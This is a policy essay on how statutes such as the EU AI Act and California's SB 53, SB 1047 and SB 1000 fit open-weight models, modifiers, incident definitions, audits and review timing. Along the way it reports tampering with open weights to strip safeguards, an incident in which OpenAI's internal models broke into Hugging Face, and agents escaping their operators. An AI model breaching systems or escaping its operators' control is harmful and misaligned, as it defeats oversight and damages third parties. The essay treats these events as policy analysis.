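Anyone can modify an open-weight model, so a law must specify when a person who modifies one takes on a developer's duties. Winter and Bullock note that under the EU AI Act it is often unclear whether a modification creates a new model, with its own full set of duties, or a new version of the old one.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the computation that trained the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, that means fine-tuning on more than 5.2 trillion tokens. *Deep Ignorance* tested attacks that tried to restore knowledge that filtering had removed, and the longest used about 300 million tokens. The same attack on the Llama model would use about 1/17,000 of the threshold, and removing refusals takes far less work.

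SB 1047 would have required at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of fine-tuning as well as the $10 million cost. Like the EU's test, this measures how much work the modifier did, not what the work was for. A broadcaster that teaches a model te reo Māori should not owe the duties of a frontier laboratory, so the test is reasonable in that case, but it works poorly for B, who made A's model much more dangerous at almost no cost.

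The rules on modifiers differ so much that B's position depends mainly on which law a court applies:

| Law | When a modifier takes on duties | B, who removed the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act guidelines | The change uses over a third of the original computation | No duties |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Fine-tuning uses 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and costs $10 million | No duties, and A remains responsible |
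| EU Product Liability Directive | A commercial supplier makes a "substantial" modification outside the manufacturer's control | Probably none, if B is a hobbyist |
| California's SB 1000 | Someone "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a public system | Duties, if the model makes images, video or audio |

### A permanent label on a file anyone can edit

SB 1000, a California law on labelling AI-generated media, shows how badly a duty can fit published weights. It amends the *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), which took effect on 2 August 2026 and applied only to systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users. Most of those are services that companies run on their own servers. SB 1000 became law on 30 September as Chapter 861, according to CalMatters' database of state bills (2026). It took effect immediately and removed the million-user minimum.

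The law now covers anyone whose generative AI system is "publicly accessible" in California. That person must put a hidden, machine-readable label in every image, video or audio file the system creates. The label must name the provider and the system, give the time, and be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with".

A company that hosts an image generator can add the label on its own servers before the user receives the picture. Someone who downloads the weights also runs the labelling program, so they can delete it. A developer can train the model to put a faint mark in every picture, but further training can weaken or remove the mark.

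The final text requires the label only "to the extent it is technically feasible". A court might decide that no permanent label is feasible for open weights, so their developers have no duty to label, or it might require the best label available, even though users can remove it. The second reading seems more sensible, because a removable label still identifies pictures from people who don't bother to remove it. But the law does not specify which reading applies. The penalty is $5,000 for each day of violation, so a student who left an unlabelled image model online for 30 days could owe $150,000.

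Legislators did fix one badly fitting clause. The August version of the bill required a developer to terminate an identifiable licensee's licence within 72 hours of learning that the licensee had modified the system so that it no longer complied. Many open licences are irrevocable, so their developers could not have obeyed. The final version lets the developer send a notice instead. The licensee must then fix the system or stop using it, and report back within 96 hours. If it does not, the developer must tell the state's attorney general. The law also says that developers have no duty to monitor what licensees do. A developer of open weights can meet these requirements, although A could not send B the notice because it does not know who B is.

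Hosts may face a bigger change. TechInformed reports that additional duties for platforms that offer models for download start on 1 January 2027. From then on, a platform must not "knowingly make available" a system that does not add the labels. This would have affected few models under the million-user minimum, but it could now affect nearly every downloadable image, video or audio model. A cautious host might remove any model whose uploader won't promise that it complies.

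The label would do nothing about D's attack, because the law does not cover text or code. But legislators can easily repeat the mistake when they write control duties for more dangerous models, as the shutdown clauses in SB 1047 and the AI Kill Switch Act show.

### Definitions that decide the case

SB 1000 avoids the common dispute over what counts as "open source" by defining a hosting platform as one that offers "source code or model weights" for download. Anyone can tell whether a website does that. The EU's exemptions, by contrast, depend on the open-source label, which EU laws define inconsistently.

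"Substantial modification" has a different problem, because laws use the phrase for unrelated purposes. In the EU's Product Liability Directive, it helps decide who the manufacturer is. SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model but doesn't define the term. If a developer improves its model a little every week, each update may be too small to count as substantial, even though the model at the end of the year is very different from the one in the last report. The Great American AI Act draft defined both "material modification" and "substantial modification", so that it had separate terms for different purposes.

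A statute's definition of release can also fail to cover how weights become public. In February 2023, Meta shared the first Llama model with approved researchers, and someone posted the weights publicly about a week later. SB 53 does not count sharing a model as deployment if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A developer could therefore give weights to 50 outside testers without publishing a transparency report. If a tester leaked them, the developer would have to report the leak as a critical safety incident only if it resulted in "death or bodily injury".

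SB 53's definition of "catastrophic risk" also fits open weights poorly. The billion dollars of damage must arise from "a single incident". If six criminals each used A's model to do $200 million of damage to a different hospital network, the total would be $1.2 billion, but no single incident would reach the threshold. Open weights make this more likely because many people can misuse the same model independently. And unless the model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack counts only if it happens with "no meaningful human oversight". If D directs the model step by step, D's attack could fall outside the definition however much damage it does.

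SB 1047 set its property-damage threshold at $500 million, according to Lawfare. Just Security considers SB 53's higher threshold reasonable but objects that crossing it only requires a company to report on its precautions, not to withhold the model.

EU legislators wrote their definition of a "serious incident" for AI systems and did not adapt it when they added the rules on models, as LawAI explains in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. The definition covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights, and "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. A hospital network that restores its computers from backups after a week has suffered a serious disruption, but perhaps not an irreversible one. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the only category that plausibly applied was harm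 to property or the environment. In a guide to SB 53, LawAI concludes that the same breach probably did not meet California's definition of a reportable incident either.

### Audits without agreed tests

A law can define all its terms clearly and still require a test that nobody has designed. Khan (2026), of the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, makes this argument in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* about a proposal that OpenAI published in June. OpenAI wanted Congress to build on the laws in California, New York and Illinois, add compulsory federal evaluations and outside audits, and override state rules on the same risks.

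Khan objects that the evaluations and audits depend on methods that "do not yet exist". There is no agreed way to measure loss of control or how much AI is speeding up its own development. The proposal never defines "severe risk", though several of its duties depend on the term. It also relies on a supply of qualified auditors that doesn't exist. Khan compares the proposal to a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which four years later still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

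Congress could make this worse by overriding state law before the tests are built. The override can happen in a day, while building the tests may take years, and until they are ready the state rules will be gone and the federal ones won't work. Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer could also release its model if the government missed the deadline for evaluating it, so an overloaded agency could let through an open-weight model that nobody could recall.

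Khan adds that the proposal's incident reporting "does not map onto open-weight release", where developers may never learn of an incident.

The criticism that testing methods are missing is strongest for loss of control and weaker for misuse of open weights. OpenAI has shown how to fine-tune a model for harm and measure the result, and *TamperBench* offers a standard set of attacks. But no rule sets how hard a tester must try. An auditor who attacked the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* with only 100 million tokens of training would pass them, while one who trained for long enough might fail them, and both could truthfully report that they had tested the models for tampering.

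California is building an AI audit system while the standards are still being developed. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), one of the two bills Governor Newsom signed in September sets criteria for independent verifiers. The other requires a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and, from that date, bars unregistered people from carrying out the audits it covers. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that national and international standards were unfinished. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts California as the third state with such a framework, after Connecticut and Virginia.

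The long lead time addresses part of the objection. But the audits check whether a company has the internal controls it needs to comply with state law. If the law does not require A to test an altered version of its model, A can pass an audit without doing so.

### Rules written for an earlier danger

Legislators also have to guess how harm will happen. Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Congress aimed the Act at home taping, but the personal computer soon made it mostly obsolete. In 1999, a federal appeals court held that the Act did not cover an early MP3 player, because the device copied its music from a computer's hard drive.

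Many AI rules assume that the danger begins when a company releases a model and a criminal misuses it. The attack on Hugging Face came from inside OpenAI, from a model the company had not released. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) warns that rules for external deployment may miss such risks. Its example is Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. A transparency report due at release would have come too late to warn anyone about the risks during those weeks.

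SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries about internal use, but normally only every three months. A model could be used internally for six weeks between two reports, and LawAI notes that the law doesn't specify what the summaries must contain. After the July breach, LawAI's Mackenzie Arnold called for greater visibility into internal deployments and mandatory incident reports that the government could investigate.

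Rules on internal use would also help with open-weight models, because an inspector who saw a model during the weeks it was used only internally could still prevent a bad release.

However, such rules usually cover only the company that trained the model. A bank could download K3.1 Pro and run hundreds of agents on its own servers. If the agents escaped and attacked another company, much as in the July breach, SB 53 would not require the bank to report it, because the bank is not a frontier developer. Moonshot might never find out. Legislators who update their rules for escaped agents will have to include the firms that run them, or the same gap will remain for open-weight models.

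### Mistakes and bargains

A statute can fit the technology poorly because lawmakers didn't understand it or because they compromised. Knowing what they understood before they voted, and whether they had a better clause available, helps distinguish the two. The EU's definition of a serious incident looks like a mistake, because no obvious interest group gained from the poor fit.

SB 1047's cost threshold was probably a political compromise. Winter and Bullock observe that earlier versions of the bill had no cost test and used a definition that was easier to update. They think the sponsors added the $100 million threshold to reassure start-ups. Lawmakers accepted a less accurate definition to win support, but the governor vetoed the bill.

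Ignorance also seems unlikely to explain SB 53's compute threshold. DeepSeek had published R1 eight months before the bill became law, so everyone involved could see that a leading model might need far less than 10²⁶ FLOP. A lower threshold would have covered more companies and created more opponents. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the bill lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them.

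SB 1000 seems to widen the law partly on purpose and partly by oversight. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), a fiscal analysis, warned that covering more providers might bring more lawsuits, so lawmakers knew that they were widening the law. But a California Assembly analysis listed the loss of the million-user minimum among "various minor adjustments". That change is minor for a large company that already labels its images, but it is the most important one in the bill for a student who publishes an image model. The analysts may not have had that student in mind.

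The two kinds of error need different remedies. An expert could have told the Assembly how SB 1000 would affect people who publish weights, and a one-line amendment could still protect them. Expert advice would not have put SB 1047's duty of reasonable care into SB 53, because lawmakers knew what that duty would do and left it out to get a bill the governor would sign.

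## What helps a legislature keep pace?

No remedy tried so far lets a legislature write detailed rules as fast as AI changes. Technical advisers can catch drafting errors but cannot settle political disputes. Agencies can revise a definition faster than Congress can, but they often take longer than the few months by which open-weight models trail closed ones. Courts can apply a general duty of care to any new model, but usually years after its release. For open-weight models, a law's start date matters as much as its content, and legislators could bring the simplest duties into force within weeks.

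### Technical advice

Congress once had its own technology advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, governed the office. For each study, OTA's staff consulted outside experts and affected industries. In its reports, OTA set out options and the likely effects of each, and usually left the choice to Congress. In its last years it had about 140 permanent staff and cost a little over $20 million a year. It published about 750 reports over its lifetime.

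At least two of these reports probably influenced legislation. In 1983 OTA found little scientific support for using lie detectors to screen job applicants, and in 1988 Congress barred most private employers from using them. In 1985 OTA reported that the law gave email little or no protection from surveillance. A Senate committee cited that report the next year when it recommended the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which extended wiretapping law to email. But members had asked for the email study because they were already considering a law, so it is unclear what Congress would have done without it. OTA had less effect where powerful interests disagreed. It examined encryption controls in 1994, but Congress passed no law on them.

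Republicans won both chambers of Congress in 1994 after promising to shrink government, and closing the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) let them start the cuts with Congress itself. Critics said that OTA duplicated other agencies' work and that its reports, which often took more than a year, arrived too late for votes. Some conservatives also resented its sceptical studies of President Reagan's missile defence plan. Congress stopped funding OTA in 1995 but never repealed the statute that created it, so new funding could revive it.

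The Congressional Research Service still answers members' questions, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, set up a science and technology team in 2019 that writes similar assessments. Neither has a bipartisan board of legislators, as OTA did.

A revived OTA would need to work differently to help with open-weight models. An 18-month study would describe models several generations old. Staff who could comment within days on a bill such as SB 1000 would be more useful.

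### When the regulated company writes the draft

Legislators who lack enough advisers of their own often turn to the companies they want to regulate. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said policymakers had wanted to see what the company's June policy framework would look like as a bill (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

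Anthropic's leaked draft AI safety bill would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would need a federal court order.

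This test would rarely stop a release of open weights. Before A published its model, Commerce would have had to show that a disaster was imminent, even though the harm depended on what strangers like B and D would choose to do months later. An attack the size of D's would also be too small to meet the test unless it seriously injured more than 50 people. 陈 (2026) observes in *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, a Chinese commentary on the draft, that no publicly known AI incident would have met it.

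Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, collects several other objections from safety advocates to Anthropic's draft bill. The independent evaluators who check models could certify themselves, and the developer could pay them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. The court would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not tell it to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and the draft would displace state laws such as SB 53, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Hashim does consider the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security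 and on models that escape containment.

Cimino replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it. He said the draft preserved state common law on liability, which would leave the hospitals' negligence claim intact. He compared the blocking proposal to existing court orders against urgent workplace and chemical hazards, and argued that such a strong power needs protection against abuse. He defended the damage thresholds as coming from California law, but accepted that it was probably time to reconsider them.

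That defence leaves out the different roles the thresholds play in each law. California uses them to define the risks that a company must assess and report on, so a high threshold means companies have less to report. In Anthropic's draft, the thresholds determine whether the government can stop a release. Mowshowitz adds that under workplace safety law an official can obtain a temporary order before the employer has been heard, and argues that under AI law, too, the model should be stopped first and the case argued afterwards. This suits open weights well, as long as the order comes before publication and the developer can challenge it quickly.

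In December Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company should not have presented the text as something like a finished bill and that its preemption was too broad. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that he denied giving up on strict regulation. He promised to support compulsory tests, employee-like access for evaluators, and federal rules that are mainly a minimum. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, calls the reception of his proposals outside Anthropic "chilly".

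Legislators should keep asking companies for information that they need and companies have, such as how long a test takes and what it costs. The problem in this case was secrecy, and Anthropic promised a revision within days of the leak because outsiders could finally read the text. A legislature could get much of this benefit with little effort by publishing any bill text that a regulated company sends it.

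### Letting an agency revise the definitions

Congress can set a law's purpose and let an agency update the details. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 shows why this can help. It defined the models that needed scrutiny partly by size, requiring at least tens of billions of parameters. Six months later, Meta released Llama 3 8B. As NTIA noted, this model was too small to meet the definition but beat Llama 2 70B, which did meet it, on several tests.

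American drug law addresses a similar problem through delegation. Chemists can evade a ban on a named drug by slightly changing the molecule, so since 1984 the Attorney General has been able to ban a new substance temporarily on 30 days' notice, without waiting for Congress. Chemists still made new variants of fentanyl faster than the government could ban them, and in 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration temporarily banned the whole family. Congress kept extending that ban and made it permanent in 2025. A rule that named dangerous models would fail in the same way, because B could alter a listed model and rename it. A rule based on what a model can do would be harder to evade, but it might also cover harmless models. Scientists made a similar complaint about the fentanyl ban, which they said hindered research on harmless compounds.

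The Supreme Court has made loosely worded delegation to agencies riskier. Under a 1984 rule known as *Chevron* deference, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Court abolished that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a dispute over a statute that did not clearly say who should pay for government observers on herring boats. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may find an agency's view persuasive.

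The July text of the FRONTIER Act contains conflicting phrases about whether help from a rival open-weight model counts as publicly available. Under *Chevron*, Commerce could have chosen either reading if both were reasonable. Now a judge would decide, perhaps years after the first disputed release, and the agency could not change the answer as models improved.

But the Court also said that Congress may give an agency discretion, in which case judges check that the agency stays within its limits and reasons properly. A drafter can therefore avoid much of the problem by defining a frontier model as one that the Under Secretary designates by rule, based on tested abilities. The agency could then update the definition every year, which it could not do if the statute itself defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Congress still has to state the purpose and limits clearly,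 because courts are suspicious when an agency claims sweeping power from vague words.

*Loper Bright* concerns the meaning of statutes, and courts still usually accept an agency's reasonable findings of fact. But under Anthropic's draft, the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, so a judge would have to form an independent view of how dangerous a model was.

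The SAFE AI Act draft gives officials much more discretion. Rep. Sara Jacobs's office describes the bill as "built to adapt as the technology changes". According to Hashim and colleagues, it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow. Because the power is explicit, it should hold up better under *Loper Bright* than an implied one would.

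Agencies can be slow too. The 16 major federal rules that GAO examined in 2009 took an average of about four years to complete. Officials must normally publish a proposal, read the comments and answer the important ones, or a court may strike the rule down. The EU has a quicker way to change its main threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can change the figure itself, and the Parliament and member states then have three months to object, or six if they ask for more time.

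### Codes of practice and technical standards

Legislators can also leave the details to experts and industry. The EU's AI Act does this in two ways, with different results.

The code of practice for general-purpose models was due on 2 May 2025. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and about a thousand people and organisations took part. The Commission published the code on 10 July, ten weeks late but three weeks before the duties began. Most leading American developers signed it. Meta, then the best-known American publisher of open weights, refused, and no Chinese developer was among the first signatories. Those companies must still obey the Act and show their compliance in some other way.

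Work on the standards for high-risk systems has gone much worse. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to deliver them by April 2025. The bodies missed that date, and the EU then postponed the duties that depended on the standards. Standards take longer partly because national delegations have to reach consensus, whereas a small group of experts could settle the text of the code. A late code also did not have to delay the duties for general-purpose models, because the Act itself states them, but companies argued that they could not meet the high-risk rules without standards.

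A code of practice would be a good place to specify how hard testers must try when they attack an open-weight model. It could require fine-tuning on at least 300 million tokens this year, the most that *Deep Ignorance* used, and raise the figure when attackers find cheaper methods. But legislators would have to make the test itself compulsory, because the developers most likely to fail it could otherwise decline to sign the code.

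### Review dates and expiry dates

A review clause requires someone to reconsider a law on a fixed date. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The first recommendations could include a way to cover models like DeepSeek's R1, which falls below the law's compute threshold, but the legislature would still have to pass the change.

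American copyright law has a stronger version of scheduled review. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (1998) generally bans people from breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, including software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress must decide which uses to exempt, and can do so without a new statute. Security researchers won an exemption in 2015 and a broader one in 2018. In 2024, researchers asked for another exemption to test generative AI for bias and other faults. The Copyright Office advised against it, mainly because the researchers' real obstacle was that companies could close their accounts, which the Act does not govern. The schedule guaranteed the researchers a decision, but the review could only grant exemptions from the ban Congress passed in 1998.

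A sunset clause goes further and ends the law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. This pressures legislators to look at the evidence, but a law can also lapse when hardly anyone wants it to. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies from liability for sharing information about cyberattacks. Both parties and the White House broadly supported renewing it, but a wider deadlock held up the renewal and the law expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it six weeks later in a spending bill.

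For open weights, the effect of a sunset depends on what expires. If a requirement to test models before release lapsed for six weeks, developers could publish untested weights, and reviving the rule would not bring them back. Sunsets are safer on measures that loosen control, such as a safe harbour for developers or a block on state laws. For example, the Great American AI Act draft limited its preemption of state laws to three years, as Roll Call reported. If Congress did nothing more, the states would then get their power back.

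### General duties of care

A legislature does not need to update a duty of reasonable care when a new kind of model appears. In 1932, a court applied that duty to hold tugboat owners liable for going without radios. The same duty could make a developer liable for publishing weights without testing an altered copy. It has no compute threshold, and it can cover someone who modifies a model as easily as the developer.

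The drawback is that developers learn what the duty requires one case at a time. If A publishes weights in 2027 and D attacks in 2028, an appeal court might not rule before 2032. Many cases never produce a ruling. In *Garcia*, the leading chatbot case, the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app's design was defective.

British workplace safety law has combined a general duty with specific guidance for half a century. In 1972 a committee led by Lord Robens concluded that there were too many detailed safety rules and that they went out of date quickly. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 therefore requires employers to protect workers, and other people their work affects, "so far as is reasonably practicable". Regulators approve codes that explain what this means in particular industries. If an employer on trial did not follow the relevant code, it must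 prove that it met the duty in another way. Deaths at work have fallen by roughly four-fifths since 1974, although the decline of mining and heavy industry accounts for some of the fall.

The same design would work for open weights. A statute could require reasonable care before release, and a code updated every year could describe the tests that currently count as reasonable. Developers could then know in advance what the law expects, without the statute becoming obsolete. The British Act also relies on inspectors, who can stop dangerous work before anyone is hurt. Without something similar, a duty of care over weights would mostly be enforced after publication.

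### Acting when the evidence crosses a line

In July 2024 NTIA recommended that the US government neither restrict open weights nor rule out restrictions. It found too little evidence for either course and proposed a cycle of collecting evidence, evaluating it and acting on it. For each serious risk, officials would choose early warning signs, set a threshold for each, and prepare possible responses, from better protection for likely targets to a ban on publishing certain weights.

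Hacking shows how this could have worked. Officials could have chosen AISI's simulated networks as the warning sign and a closed model's first complete attack as the threshold, which Claude Mythos Preview met in April 2026. The prepared response could have been a requirement to test altered versions of the strongest open-weight models before release. The government would have had about seven months to act before 4 November, when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which can also complete an attack on a small network.

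The government did little of this. NTIA had warned that it lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks and respond to them. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the report. The AI Safety Institute, which NTIA had expected to test leading models, became CAISI that June, and in July the administration's AI Action Plan encouraged open-weight models. CAISI continued to collect evidence, evaluating DeepSeek's models in 2025 and testing Kimi K3 in 2026. But the government appears never to have published thresholds that would trigger a response, and the White House left open models out of its 2026 review.

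NTIA's plan was only a recommendation, so officials could abandon it without breaking any law. A statute could make the response automatic once a model crosses the threshold, unless officials publish reasons for delay. Companies would then have more reason to dispute the measurements. For example, when models compromised AISI's hardest test network in December, a setup error had given them extra access at the start. If a restriction had depended on that test, a developer could fairly have argued for rerunning it. The law would need to specify who decides such disputes and how quickly.

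### Emergency powers and the 18-month wait

Most of the SAFE AI Act draft would take effect 18 months after enactment. AISI's hacking tests give an idea of how much can change in that time. Suppose Congress had passed such a law on 1 April 2026:

| Time after enactment | Event |
|---|---|
| Within the first month | Claude Mythos Preview becomes the first model to beat a small AISI network, and GPT-5.5 the second |
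| 7 months | Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| 8 months | AISI reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have beaten its hardest network |
| 18 months | The law's routine testing begins, in October 2027 |

AISI concluded from the April results that the gains extended beyond one company's family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of AISI's hardest individual tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. It finished one in under 11 minutes, while a human expert might need about 12 hours.

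These tests overstate what the models could do to a well-run hospital, because nobody was defending the hardest network. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, though that is realistic for open-weight models.

AISI also measures the length of hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, counted in the hours a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, it had estimated eight months. At the faster rate, the length would double about 3.8 times during an 18-month delay. If models could handle one day's expert work when the law passed, they could handle about 14 days' work when testing began. At the slower rate, they could handle nearly five days' work. Nobody knows whether either trend will last that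 long, but the newer models had already exceeded earlier projections.

Some delay is justified because the government has to hire evaluators and write standards, and companies need time to comply. In the meantime, the SAFE draft relies on emergency halting orders. Officials can issue these quickly because they can skip most of the usual procedure, but that also makes the orders easy to misuse. The administration's unexplained export restrictions on Fable 5 are a recent example, and Mowshowitz argues that they damaged trust in American technology abroad. Also, during the 18 months, nobody would have to give officials the test results they would need to act before publication.

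Congress could fill that gap by starting different duties at different times, as it did in the Take It Down Act. The act's criminal ban applied immediately in May 2025, while platforms had a year to build their removal systems. An AI law could start within weeks to require developers to notify CAISI 30 days before publishing powerful weights and to send it whatever tests they had run. This would need only a short form and a secure place to send it. Government testing and licensed auditors could follow when they were ready.

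### The case for waiting

Early rules can be hard to correct. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, which followed OTA's advice on email, let investigators obtain messages without a full search warrant once they had been stored for more than 180 days. Storage was expensive then, and a message left on a company's computer for six months looked abandoned. People now keep email for decades. A federal appeals court held in 2010 that the Constitution requires a warrant, and in 2016 the House voted 419 to 0 to fix the statute. The Senate never passed the bill, and the 180-day rule is still in the statute.

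A power to revise the 180-day figure might have prevented this, but better advice would not have, because Congress was well informed when it wrote the law.

NTIA also argued for waiting because banning open weights in 2024 would have cut off much of the evidence needed to judge them. This argument was sound at the time. Open-weight models were far weaker than today's, and researchers have since used published weights to study safeguards.

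The argument for waiting to legislate is much weaker once models can carry out complete attacks. Waiting is useful when it keeps options open, but each release of dangerous weights permanently removes one. Legislators still have good reason to take time over the definitions in a strict liability law, since a mistake there could distort developers' decisions for decades. They have less reason to wait on a 30-day notice rule, because a mistaken one would delay some harmless models by a month, and Congress could let it expire after two years if officials had found nothing worth stopping.
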